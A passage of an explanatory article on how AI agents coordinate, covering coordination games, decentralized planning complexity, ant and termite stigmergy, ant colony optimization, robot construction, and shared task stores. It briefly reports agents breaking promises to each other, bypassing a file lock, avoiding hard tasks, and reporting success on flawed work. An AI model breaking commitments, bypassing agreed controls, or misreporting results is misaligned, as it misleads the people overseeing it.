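# How AI agents coordinate: traces, negotiation, modelling other minds and delegation

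## What agents have to coordinate, and why they need a protocol

Multi-agent coordination is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how several programs, each making its own decisions, fit their actions together. Much of the theory dates from the 1980s and 1990s, when researchers worked on the problem for robots, computer networks and factory schedules. Coordination is now an everyday engineering problem because developers set groups of language models to work on the same code and files.

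An agent is a program that repeatedly observes, decides and acts to reach a goal. The 1995 survey *Intelligent agents* listed four properties of an agent: it runs without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes around it, and takes the initiative. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents that run on language models more briefly, as models using tools in a loop. The model reads some text, picks a tool (to run a command, edit a file or send a message, for example), receives the result as more text, and repeats the process. "Agentic AI" is a looser term. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* applies it to systems of several coordinated agents that divide a task among themselves.

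A model's context is the text available to it when it makes a decision. An agent doesn't know what other agents have done unless that information is in its context, even if they all run on the same model. For example, it won't otherwise know that another agent renamed a function a minute ago. Putting everything in every agent's context is a poor solution because a model's recall gets worse as its context grows. Anthropic reports this for all models, though some degrade more gradually than others. Information about other agents therefore competes for space with information the agent needs for its own task.

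The example used throughout is a team of four agents that has to move an online shop to a new payment provider. The checkout agent rewrites the page where customers pay. The gateway agent writes the code that communicates with the provider. The records agent moves saved customers and past orders, and the refunds agent rebuilds the tool staff use to return money. The checkout page must pass each payment to the gateway code, but the agents have not yet agreed on a format. The page could send the amount as a whole number of cents, 1999, or as a decimal, 19.99. Either format would work, but if the page sends 1999 and the gateway code reads it as dollars, the customer pays a hundred times the price.

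### Dependencies

A dependency exists between two activities when the way one agent carries out the first affects whether the second can succeed. Malone and Crowston built their framework in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994) on this idea, defining coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". Activities that don't depend on each other therefore need no coordination. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers agents with conflicting interests and includes competition as one way of managing a dependency.

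Some dependencies come from shared resources. Suppose the provider's test account accepts one session at a time and all four agents want it. Malone and Crowston describe three workers in a workshop who need the same machine. They can use it first come, first served, keep to fixed time slots, let a manager decide, or bid for it. An agent's time is also a scarce resource, so the same methods apply to assigning tasks.

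Other dependencies arise because one task needs what another produces. The refunds agent cannot look up an old payment until the records agent has moved it. The refunds agent has to be told that the records are ready, and the records have to reach it in a form it can use. The need for a usable form is easy to forget and often isn't met.

Agents also have to coordinate timing. The shop must switch the old provider off and the new one on at the same time, or some customers will pay twice or not at all. Other actions must not happen at the same time. Suppose an account holds 100 and two processes read that balance at the same moment. One adds a deposit of 50 and writes back 150, and the other adds 30 and writes back 130. The account ends at 150 or 130, depending on which process wrote last, instead of the correct 180.

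Another kind of dependency arises when separately made parts must fit together. In Malone's example, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Coordination Theory*, one engineer designs a car's engine and another designs its body, and both have to go into the same vehicle. He calls this the least obvious kind. The result can be useless even if both engineers finish on time and stay out of each other's way. The amount field in the shop is a dependency of this kind, and it causes a lot of trouble for such a small part of the system.

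### Two interfaces and two willing agents

Agents that want the same thing may still fail to coordinate, and a small game shows why. The checkout agent and the gateway agent each choose a format without hearing from the other. Each gains 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ.

| | Gateway agent picks cents | Gateway agent picks decimal |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkout agent picks cents** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
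| **Checkout agent picks decimal** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agents have no conflict over which format to use, but they can still fail to match. Suppose the checkout agent picks cents with probability *p* and the gateway agent picks cents with probability *q*. They match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If both flip fair coins, this is ¼ + ¼, so they fail half the time. If only one flips a coin, the other can't improve the odds, because when *p* = ½ the formula gives ½ for any *q*. With ten equally good formats and random choices, the chance of a match falls to one in ten. If all four agents had to pick the same format out of two, coin flips would succeed one time in eight.

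Both matching cells are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its choice alone. Because the payoffs are the same in both cells, an agent cannot use them to decide which cell to aim for.

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot talk to each other often converge on whatever option stands out, which he called a focal point. If two people each try to name the same number between 1 and 100, only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, yet people often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games like this. The models often matched or beat human groups, but did clearly worse on a set of questions where the obvious answer depended on culture. More reasoning did not help. One model wrote long justifications and then chose the first item on the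 list, even though the experimenters had shuffled it.

Copies of a single model ought to have an advantage, since each can use its own choice to predict the other's. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thirteen models in about 53,000 one-shot games. It scored the worst symmetric equilibrium (the coin flips in the game above) as 0, the best possible outcome as +1 and the worst as −1. Two frontier models scored well above 0 in nearly every two-player game. Several smaller open-weight models did well when they had to match, but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose *different* actions, where thinking alike is a handicap. In a two-option game, a score of −0.5 means that the agents differ one time in four, compared with one in two for coin flips. Larger groups were harder still. With four to six agents in two teams and three actions each, most of the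 open-weight models scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. The study left the frontier models out of the team games because of the cost, so we don't know how far their scores would have fallen.

A message such as "I am sending cents" can settle the format if only one agent sends one. If both write at the same moment and name different formats, each must then yield or insist, and their formats will match only if one yields and the other insists. If both yield, each switches to the other's format and they still don't match. A rule that both had beforehand, for instance that the gateway agent's choice stands, resolves this.

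Experiments with working code roughly support this. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built paired programming tasks, some of which closely resemble the shop. In those tasks, each of two agents gets its own request, and their code must share an interface that neither request specifies. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded on 86% of them. Two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, succeeded on 57%. The rate was 60% when each was told that the other existed, 63% when they had a message channel, and 71% when they were instructed to announce every intended change and reconcile it before going on. The last two setups each used about 1.4 times as many tokens as the single agent.

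The steps between 57% and 71% are too small, on that sample, to rule out chance. Six other configurations with open-weight models averaged 53% unaware, 58% aware and 64 to 66% with a channel, compared with 72% for one agent. The pooled gain from the channel over awareness alone was statistically significant, so talking helps somewhat, but it uses tokens. In just over half of the Opus failures on these interface tasks, the two pieces of code merged without conflicts but then failed because they used mismatched names, function signatures or data structures. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result with earlier models. Messages reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate, partly because agents did not do what they had promised.

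### Why nobody computes the best plan

One way to try to avoid all this is to work out the best joint plan in advance and give each agent its part. A standard mathematical model of that task is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step, every agent receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of the state, and picks an action. The actions and chance together determine the next state and a single reward that all the agents share. The process stops after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. A plan gives each agent a rule that names an action for every sequence of observations it might have had so far. In a 2000 conference paper, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman gave the example of two robots pushing a box. The robots lose time whenever they stop to communicate, so they must know what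 to do in between.

The planner in this model knows exactly how the world works, and only the execution is split between the agents. Even so, the number of possible plans grows very quickly. If two agents each have two possible observations and two possible actions per step, then over three steps each agent can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories. Each agent therefore has 2⁷ = 128 possible rules for choosing its actions, and the pair has 128 × 128 = 16,384 plans. Over five steps, each agent has 31 possible histories and the pair has 2⁶² plans, which is more than four billion billion.

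A problem with many possible plans can still be easy if a clever method can skip nearly all of them. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), proved that no such method can be fast in general. It showed that deciding whether some plan earns at least a given expected reward is NEXP-complete for two agents, even when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine could settle in exponential time if it could guess the solution and only had to check it. A NEXP-complete problem belongs to this class and is as hard as any problem in it.

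For comparison, the problem for one agent that sees the whole state can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. For one agent with a partial view, it is PSPACE-complete, which most theorists think is hard, though nobody has proved it. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP contains problems with no polynomial-time solution, so the decentralized problem with two agents has none either. If NEXP is also larger than plain exponential time, as they believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time. The result holds even when the two agents' observations together reveal the complete state, so it is enough that each agent lacks information the other has.

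The reason lies in the proof, which starts from a puzzle about covering an enormous grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles are compatible. The process picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square. The agents lose reward if they name different tiles for the same square or incompatible tiles for adjacent squares. Neither agent knows which square the other got, so they can be sure of avoiding this loss only if both answer from the same complete, valid tiling of the grid. Finding their best plan therefore means solving the puzzle. The agents face the same problem as in the game of cents and decimals, but with an enormous number of squares to agree on instead of one amount field.

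This result applies only to worst cases and exact optima. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2004), identified restricted classes of the problem, some of which are solvable in polynomial time. In one such restriction, an agent's actions do not affect what happens in the other's part of the world. The problem also becomes easier if communication is free and every agent shares all it observes at every step, because the group is then in effect one agent with a partial view. For language-model agents, that would mean filling each context with everybody's observations. Exact planning also requires transition probabilities, which no one has for an online shop. The theorem removes the hope of a general procedure that always finds the best joint plan with a tolerable amount of computation, so designers have to settle for rules that work well enough.

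### What a protocol fixes

A coordination protocol is a set of such rules, specifying what agents may signal, to whom, when, and what follows from each signal. "The gateway agent writes the payment format into a shared file before anyone else touches payment code, and the others follow the file" is a simple but complete protocol. It will not find the best interface, but agents that obey it cannot end up in the 0, 0 cells of the table.

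Mediratta and colleagues name four things that a protocol for language-model agents must settle: when each agent acts, what it can see of the others' work, whether and how agents can exchange information, and how their results are combined. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) adds who has the authority to decide (which the two polite agents had not settled), when the process ends, and what happens if an agent fails.

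Some technical standards are also called protocols but do much less. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects agents to tools and data. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes it as a standard for what an agent can do, not for how agents should deal with one another. Google's A2A standard carries messages between agents, but according to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), its specification does not define negotiation or conflict resolution as such. Two agents can exchange messages over A2A without error and still each insist on their own format.

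Coordination protocols fall into four broad families, which working systems usually mix. In stigmergy, an agent leaves a trace in a shared environment, such as a file or a mark on a task list, that prompts another agent's next action. In negotiation, agents exchange proposals, by bidding for tasks or bargaining over terms, until they reach a binding result. Agents that use theory of mind predict one another's actions by modelling what the others believe and intend. For example, the checkout agent might infer from the gateway agent's earlier code that amounts are in cents. In hierarchical decomposition, an orchestrator splits the goal into subtasks, defines the interface between them and assigns the subtasks to other agents.

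We can compare these methods, which otherwise have little in common, by asking three questions. The first is what each agent must know. An agent following the rule about the shared file needs to know only where the file is and who may write to it, whereas an agent that relies on prediction needs a fairly accurate picture of the other agent.

Coordination uses tokens, makes agents wait and exposes them to failures. If every agent messages every other, four agents send 12 messages a round and a hundred send 9,900. If each agent instead sends one message to a coordinator and gets one back, the totals fall to 8 and 200, but everything stops if the coordinator fails. Malone and Crowston report the same tradeoff from formal models of markets and hierarchies, where the centralized schemes had lower coordination costs but were more vulnerable when a processor failed.

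Methods of coordination also differ in the record they leave. Someone investigating why the shop overcharged its customers can open the shared file or read through the bids. If both agents guessed what the other would do, the investigator may find two conflicting pieces of code and no exchange to read.

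## How traces in the environment coordinate ants and algorithms

Stigmergy requires the least of its agents among the four families of protocol, and even insects can use it. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word in 1959 to explain how termites repair their nest. Each termite works as if it were alone, yet the result looks planned. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes the two explanations that biologists had before then. Some treated the colony as a single organism with its own laws, but could not say what those laws were. Others thought that the insects really did work alone and that observers were imagining the coordination.

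Grassé proposed that the nest itself guides termites' work. When a termite drops a pellet of soil, the changed building site prompts that termite or any other to drop another. Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz (2000), in *Ant algorithms and stigmergy*, give the original definition of stigmergy as "stimulation of workers by the performance they have achieved". Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II*, extends the definition beyond insects, so that the trace of any action, in any medium, may stimulate a later one. This wider definition includes people editing Wikipedia, language-model agents working on shared files, and even a single agent coordinating with itself.

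A solitary mud wasp of the genus *Paralastor* is an example of the last case. It builds a funnel over its nest entrance in five stages, and the look of each finished stage is its cue to begin the next. In 1978 Smith made a hole in the neck of a funnel at the end of its third stage. The wasp examined the damage several times and then started a second funnel on top of the first, because a hole is the cue for starting one. A wasp that works this way doesn't have to remember what it has done, but it can't tell a damaged funnel from a nest that has no funnel yet. Theraulaz and Bonabeau add that if a wasp can't tell its own work from a neighbour's, two wasps could finish the same nest without any new ability, so cooperation may have begun this way.

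### Stronger traces and different traces

Theraulaz and Bonabeau divide stigmergy into two kinds. In quantitative stigmergy, the traces differ only in amount, and a stronger trace makes a response more likely. Their main example is termite pillars. Workers mix their pellets with a pheromone, a chemical signal that spreads through the air and fades. At first they drop the pellets at random. When a heap happens to reach a critical size, its smell leads workers to drop more pellets there, which strengthens the smell, and a pillar grows. If there are too few builders, the pheromone disappears between visits and the pellets stay scattered. Adding termites therefore has an abrupt effect, because pillars can appear only above a critical density.

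This account makes what termites sense seem more certain than it is. *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot* (2021) used a robot to test a different hypothesis, that humidity guides the builders.

In qualitative stigmergy, different traces trigger different actions. Paper wasps add six-sided cells to a comb, and a vacant site on its edge may already have one, two or three walls. In observed colonies, the probability of adding a cell was 0.55 at a site with three walls and 0.057 at a site with two. Theraulaz and Bonabeau simulated wasps that had no information about the shape of the whole comb. When the simulated wasps filled every two-wall or three-wall site they met, they built an indented comb with several lobes. When they used the measured probabilities, they built a round comb like those in nature, because they usually completed a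 row of cells before starting another.

### The double bridge

Ant trails are the best-studied case of quantitative stigmergy, and most of the theory comes from an experiment with a small bridge. Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, connected a nest to a food source with a bridge that split into two equally long branches. The ants deposit pheromone as they walk and tend to follow the pheromone of others. They used both branches at first, but most of them usually ended up on the same one. Von Thienen (2016), in *A new approach in understanding pheromone based collective behavior of ants*, reports that more than 80% of the ants took one branch in 10 of the 26 runs and the other branch in 13. Neither branch reached 80% in the remaining three.

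The usual model gives the probability that the next ant takes branch A:

*P*(A) = (*k* + *A*)ⁿ / [(*k* + *A*)ⁿ + (*k* + *B*)ⁿ]

*A* and *B* are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches. The constant *k* sets how much pheromone is needed to shift the choice from an even chance, and *n* sets how sharply the ants favour the stronger trail. Simulations of the bridge used *k* = 20 and *n* = 2. With no pheromone on either branch, the probability is ½. Trails of 10 and 5 give 30² / (30² + 25²) = 900 / 1,525, or 0.59. Trails of 100 and 20 give 14,400 / 16,000, or 0.90.

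Suppose each ant adds one unit to the trail it takes and the trails don't fade. Starting from 10 units on A and 5 on B, about 59 of the next hundred ants take A and 41 take B. The trails are then 69 and 46, and the probability of taking A has risen to 0.65. After another hundred ants it is about 0.70, so the small lead that A had by luck keeps growing.

A weak lead, however, does not immediately commit the colony to a branch. With pheromone levels of 10 on branch A and 5 on branch B, A has two thirds of the pheromone but gets only 59% of the ants, so the new deposits are more evenly spread than the old. At 100 and 20, A has five sixths of the pheromone and gets 90% of the ants. For *n* = 2, the ants start to divide more unevenly than the pheromone when *A* × *B* exceeds *k*², which is 400 here. The colony is still sampling both branches until that point, after which it begins to commit to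 one. With *n* = 1 the ants would never divide more unevenly than the pheromone, so the model needs a larger exponent to explain how one branch takes nearly all the traffic.

Making one branch longer turns this accidental choice into a useful one. Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, used a bridge with one branch twice as long as the other. In 13 of 14 runs, more than 80% of the ants took the short branch. The standard explanation is that ants that go out and back by the short branch return first, so that branch carries more pheromone when the next ants set out. More ants then follow it and add to the trail, without any ant comparing the two lengths. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss later tested this explanation against other mechanisms and found that laying pheromone in both directions contributed much less than U-turns did. How often ants turned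 back depended on the length and geometry of the path and on the strength of the trail.

The choice rule describes colonies better than individual ants, because researchers had fitted its constants to where the traffic ended up. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, filmed twelve groups of 1,000 ants in an empty arena and extracted about 600,000 short tracks. They could not measure the pheromone directly, so they estimated it from how many ants had passed each point. An ant's average turn, up to about 35 degrees, was proportional to the difference between the pheromone on its left and right divided by their sum. This is a form of Weber's law, which says that perception depends on the ratio between stimuli. Trails of strength 10 and 5 should therefore affect a single ant in the same way as trails of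 100 and 50, but the choice rule gives a 0.59 probability of taking the stronger trail in the first pair and 0.75 in the second.

Perna and colleagues show that a proportional response can produce an S-shaped choice if the ants' movement is noisy. An ant that leans slightly to the right at every step, but also staggers at random, will reach the fork to the right of centre more often than not, and a small increase in the lean raises that chance steeply. On a simulated bridge, ants following this rule settled at about 70% on one branch. Von Thienen measured how ants respond to known pheromone concentrations and put the resulting values into the original rule. It no longer reproduced the bridge experiments, but a version based on Weber's law did. The feedback loop still holds, but *k* = 20 and *n* = 2 shouldn't be taken for facts about an ant's nervous system.

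### An algorithm with artificial ants

Computer scientists adopted the loop but left out most of the biology. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits each of *n* cities once. Dorigo's Ant System, first published in 1991, tackles this problem by sending simulated ants from city to city. It stores a number τ*ᵢⱼ*, the artificial pheromone, for each connection between two cities *i* and *j*. All these numbers start at the same small positive value.

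Each ant begins in a random city and keeps a list of the cities it has visited. From city *i*, it chooses the next unvisited city *j* with probability

*pᵢⱼ* = (τ*ᵢⱼ*)^α (η*ᵢⱼ*)^β / Σ (τ*ᵢₗ*)^α (η*ᵢₗ*)^β

where the sum runs over all the cities *l* that the ant has yet to visit. The term η is a heuristic value, meaning a rough guess at how good a step is before any ant has tried it. In this problem it is 1 divided by the distance, so nearby cities look better. The exponents α and β set how much weight the pheromone and the guess have.

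Dorigo and colleagues report that α = 1 and β = 5 worked best in tests on fairly small problems. With these values, suppose an ant has two cities left, one 10 km away over a connection with 1 unit of pheromone and the other 20 km away over a connection with 8 units. Doubling the distance divides the heuristic part by 2⁵ = 32, and the extra pheromone multiplies the other part by 8. The ant is therefore four times as likely to choose the near city, which it does with probability 0.8. The two cities would be equally likely if the connection to the far one had 32 units.

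When all the ants have finished their tours, each one deposits *Q* / *L* on every connection it used, where *L* is the length of its tour and *Q* is a constant. With *Q* = 100, a tour of 50 km leaves 2 units on each of its connections and a tour of 80 km leaves 1.25. The program then updates every connection:

τ ← (1 − ρ)τ + the sum of the new deposits

The fraction ρ is the evaporation rate. The program repeats the cycle with the new values and keeps the best tour found.

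Setting one exponent to zero shows what the other contributes. If α = 0, the ants don't coordinate, and each favours the nearest cities. If β = 0, the ants follow only one another's trails, and Dorigo and colleagues report that they stagnate, all repeating the same mediocre tour. With too few ants, the trails evaporate before other ants reinforce them, as happens in a termite nest with too few termites. With too many, each round takes longer and the tours hardly improve. Dorigo suggested one ant per city.

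Ant System did not match the best specialised methods for the travelling salesman problem, though it compared well with other general-purpose methods of its time. Its successors, known as ant colony optimization, replace cities and roads with whatever components a solution has, and researchers have applied them to scheduling and to routing in telephone networks. Some of these programs are partly centralized. A central procedure compares all the tours and adds extra pheromone to the shortest, which no single ant could do because it has access only to its own tour.

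### How fast a trace should fade

Ant System performs badly without evaporation, because the first tours are mostly random and their deposits would go on influencing every later choice. Evaporation shrinks all the trails by the same fraction, so by itself it changes none of the probabilities, but it makes old deposits count for less relative to new ones. A deposit made *t* steps ago has shrunk to (1 − ρ)ᵗ of its original size.

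With ρ = 0.1, a trail that no ant refreshes halves in about 6.6 steps, since 0.9 to the power 6.6 is about ½. A trail that receives a constant deposit *d* at each step settles at τ = *d*/ρ, where the amount that evaporates, ρτ, equals the amount the ants add. The figures below are for *d* = 1.

| Evaporation rate ρ | Steps to halve | Level at which the trail settles | Left after 10 steps without a visit |
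|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 10 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.1% |

If a better route opens and, for simplicity, all the ants move to it at once, the old trail decays from *d*/ρ while the new one climbs towards the same level, and the two are equal after one half-life. At ρ = 0.01, the old route keeps the stronger trail for 69 steps after the ants abandon it. At ρ = 0.5, the changeover takes one step, but the trail on a good route that the ants happen to neglect for ten steps practically vanishes, and they must find the route again by chance. Ant System used ρ = 0.5 on its small test problems, which makes the latest deposit on a steadily used connection as strong as all the earlier ones together. A slow rate suits a stable world in which good routes are hard to find, while a fast one suits a world that changes. A plain file shared by software agents has ρ = 0 unless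 someone arranges for old entries to expire.

Real ants do not switch to a better route all at once, because they follow the old trail. Goss and colleagues showed this by giving a colony only a long branch, then adding a short branch half as long 30 minutes later. Dorigo and colleagues report that the colony remained trapped on the long branch. This is unsurprising under the choice rule. If the long branch has 200 units and the short one has none, the probability of taking the long branch is 220² / (220² + 20²), or 0.992. Fewer than one ant in a hundred takes the short branch, and the rest reinforce the trail on the long one.

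The pheromone also lasts long enough for the head start to matter. Perna and colleagues cite a half-life of about 30 minutes for the synthetic compound and about four hours for extracts from the ants. Faster evaporation would weaken the trap in the colony model, because ants choose almost at random when both trails are faint. With trails of 100 and 20, an ant chooses the stronger one with probability 0.90. After three half-lives without traffic, the trails fall to 12.5 and 2.5, and the probability falls to 0.68. When ants are using the trails, they add fresh pheromone during that time.

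For some time biologists took this to mean that species like the Argentine ant cannot adapt to change. Reid, Sumpter and Beekman (2011) tested that idea in *Optimisation in a natural system*, using a maze with 32,768 possible paths whose layout matched the possible moves in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. After an hour they blocked the route the ants were using, and in one version they also opened a new route through the middle. Scientific American reports that about 83% of colonies found a shortest path in the first hour and almost 86% did after the change. Colonies that had explored the maze before it contained food adapted better, which Reid and colleagues attribute to the pheromone that ants lay while exploring.

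The maze result only partly refutes the bridge result, because the old route stopped working in the maze but still led to food on the bridge. Ants in the maze ran into a wall and searched nearby. A trail system may recover well from a broken path yet miss a better one. *Solving the Towers of Hanoi* ran a similar maze with a slime mould, which rebuilt large parts of its network from scratch after the change. It hypothesises that ants have stronger positive feedback, which makes them more accurate at finding the shortest path but ties them more closely to the history of their network.

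Another limit of evaporation is that it removes only traces that agents have stopped using, so a bad trace persists if they keep following it. For example, a group of army ants that loses contact with the main column can begin following its own trail in a circle, called an ant mill. Each lap renews the trail, so it settles at *d*/ρ like any other busy trail, and the ants may keep walking until many of them die. The American naturalist William Beebe described a mill in Guyana in 1921 that was about 370 metres around and took each ant two and a half hours to complete. Ant System avoids mills because each artificial ant records where it has been and deposits nothing until it has a complete tour whose length the program can measure.

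### Robots that build from local cues

Ants and termites get whatever structure their rules produce, but an engineer usually wants a particular structure and has to find rules that will produce it, which is harder. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, solved a version of this problem with TERMES, a system of small robots that build with bricks. A user specifies the finished structure, and a program turns that design into rules for the individual robots.

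A robot can move forward and back, turn, pick up a brick, and put it down in front of itself. It can climb a step one brick high and detect bricks and other robots close by. It has four simple types of sensor and three actuators, according to the Kavli Foundation's *Robotic Construction Crew Needs No Foreman*. *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman*, from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), lists the rules. The robot circles the structure until it finds the first brick, called the seed, which it uses to keep track of its position. It then climbs on, follows fixed traffic rules, and attaches its brick at any vacant point where the surrounding bricks meet certain geometric conditions. After that it climbs off and repeats the process with another brick.

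This is qualitative stigmergy, because the arrangement of bricks determines whether a robot adds one or moves on. The robots exchange no messages about who will put a brick where. The geometric conditions matter because the robots have to build their own staircases as they go, and a brick laid too early can stop them from finishing. If two bricks went up next to a gap, for instance, they would form a step that no robot could climb, and the part of the structure beyond it might become unreachable.

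Werfel and colleagues state that the generated rules guarantee the structure the user asked for, even though each robot senses only its surroundings. The order in which the bricks are laid, and which robot lays each one, can vary between runs without changing the final shape. This guarantee is much stronger than any available for ant colony optimization with a limited number of rounds, where the best tour found may not be the shortest. The guarantee depends on the robots following the rules and the bricks staying in place.

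The guarantee also depends on advance planning, which termites don't do. A program that sees the whole structure works out the rules beforehand, and only the building is decentralized. The planning problem that Bernstein and colleagues proved so hard separates planning from execution in the same way, but TERMES avoids the difficulty because its rules only have to produce a correct structure, not do so as fast as possible.

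Central control during the building would also have advantages. *Self-organizing robots*, a news report on the project, notes that an overhead observer or constant communication can make a group more efficient and help it recover quickly from problems, but usually creates a single point of failure. Nagpal thinks the best design may lie somewhere between centralized and decentralized control.

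## Shared workspaces for software agents

Software agents that coordinate through a shared store need rules about who may write and when, because if two programs write to the same line of a file, the later write replaces the earlier one. Ants need no such rules for pheromone, since deposits on the same branch add up in any order. Computer scientists have worked on rules for shared stores since the 1970s, mostly for programs that were faster and more predictable than language models.

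### Blackboards and tuple spaces

The blackboard design comes from Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. Recognising a spoken sentence takes knowledge of sounds, words and grammar, and Hearsay-II put each kind into a separate specialist program. All the specialists monitored one shared data structure, the blackboard, which held the current guesses about the sentence at several levels, from fragments of sound up to whole phrases. When a new guess met a specialist's conditions for contributing, that specialist joined a list of candidates. A scheduler estimated which candidate would help most and ran it. The result went onto the blackboard, where it could trigger other specialists.

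In the online shop, the gateway agent might post the payment format on the board. Both the checkout agent and the refunds agent would then be candidates to run next, and the scheduler might run the checkout agent first because the shop earns nothing without a checkout page. The specialists never communicate directly, so a developer can add a fifth without changing the other four. If the scheduler runs one specialist at a time, their writes can't collide, but the team loses most of the speed it could gain from working in parallel.

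David Gelernter's Linda, published in 1985, coordinates agents through a shared store called the tuple space, without a scheduler. The store holds short ordered lists called tuples, such as ("task", "currency tests", "free"). An agent can *write* a tuple, *read* a copy of one that matches a pattern, or *take* one, which removes it from the space. A pattern may leave fields open, so ("task", anything, "free") matches any free task. If nothing matches, read and take wait until something does. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that this lets producers and consumers coordinate without naming each other.

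Taking a tuple is atomic, meaning no other operation can come between finding it and removing it. If two agents try to take the same tuple, only one gets it. This would have prevented the lost deposit in the earlier bank example. If the balance of 100 is stored as a tuple, one process takes it and the other has to wait. The first writes back 150, then the second takes that and writes 180.

Recent systems for language models combine parts of both designs. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the coordinating agent with a task queue and a shared context. Agents claim tasks from the queue whenever they are ready and publish their findings for the others to build on.

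### Two agents claim one task

Suppose the shop's agents keep their task list in an ordinary text file, and no agent has yet claimed the task of writing the currency tests.

| Time | Refunds agent | Records agent | Status in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | reads "free" | | free |
| 8 s | | reads "free" | free |
| 20 s | writes its name | | refunds agent |
| 28 s | | writes its name | records agent |

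Both agents now write the tests. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on timing. Each agent acted sensibly on what it had read, and the file contains only one name, so it doesn't show that two agents are doing the same work.

Races are much more likely with language models because the models are slow. The slides for *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on concurrency, contrast tools that run in milliseconds with models that reason for seconds or minutes, while the shared files may change several times. If both agents read the list at random moments in the same five minutes and each takes 20 seconds to decide and write, they collide when their reads fall within 20 seconds of each other. The probability of this is 1 − (280/300)², or 13%. For conventional programs that take 20 milliseconds, it is about 1 in 7,500.

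*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) includes a step log of a small collision of this sort. Two agents were working on different arithmetic problems, and neither knew that others used the store. Both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term". One wrote 52, and the other wrote 77 five seconds later. When the first agent read back 77, it judged the value incorrect and submitted 52 anyway, which it could do because the problem was easy to check.

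An atomic take prevents two agents from claiming the same task. Agents can spend as long as they like choosing a task, but only the first to request it gets it, and the other has to choose again. If an agent crashes after taking a task, the task is lost, because its tuple is no longer in the space for another agent to find.

A lease deals with crashes by giving the claim an expiry time. If the refunds agent claims the tests for 120 seconds and then crashes, the task becomes free again when the time runs out. Until then no other agent can claim it, a delay that averages 60 seconds if the crash comes at a random moment during the lease. A shorter lease reduces this delay but may expire while a slow agent is still working, which lets a second agent start the same task. Designers face a similar tradeoff when they choose how fast artificial pheromone evaporates. An agent can renew its lease, but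 a model can't do so in the middle of a long inference, so the program that runs the model has to. The store should also reject results from an agent whose lease has expired.

An optimistic write needs no reservation. Each version of the file has a number, and a write succeeds only if the number has not changed since the agent last read the file. Suppose both agents read version 12. The refunds agent's write succeeds and creates version 13, so the records agent's write fails, and it must read the file again and make one more decision. If an agent checks the version only after finishing the whole task, a failure can waste many minutes of work. The check can also reject a write unnecessarily, because a claim on an unrelated task in the same file changes the version number too.

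### What locks and retries cost

The company Cursor tried two of these methods on its own coding agents. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents first claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock, which gives one agent exclusive use of the file until that agent releases it. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without acquiring the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor then tried version-checked writes, which were simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Rules about who may write don't give agents a reason to take on difficult tasks, and Cursor eventually moved to separate planners and workers.

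Agents that claim tasks correctly can also interfere with each other in subtler ways, as *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows on a live cluster of services. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software, while another had to create a trial copy of one service, using whatever version that service was running. The repair agent listed the faulty services before the copy existed, and the other agent read the version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the trial copy ended up with the faulty software, ready to receive customers. The copy would have been sound if the agents had worked one after the other, in either order.

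The error came from what the two agents read. They never wrote to the same object, so giving each its own files to edit would not have helped. Databases prevent this kind of error by requiring serializability, which means that running several processes together must give the same result as running them one at a time in some order. Lyu and colleagues compared ways of achieving this on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials per pair. The table gives the times for the trial-copy case and the average speed over all ten pairs.

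| Method | Time for the trial copy | Correct there? | Average speed, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | yes | 1.0 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | no | about 1.5 |
| Locks | 53.1 s | yes | 1.04 |
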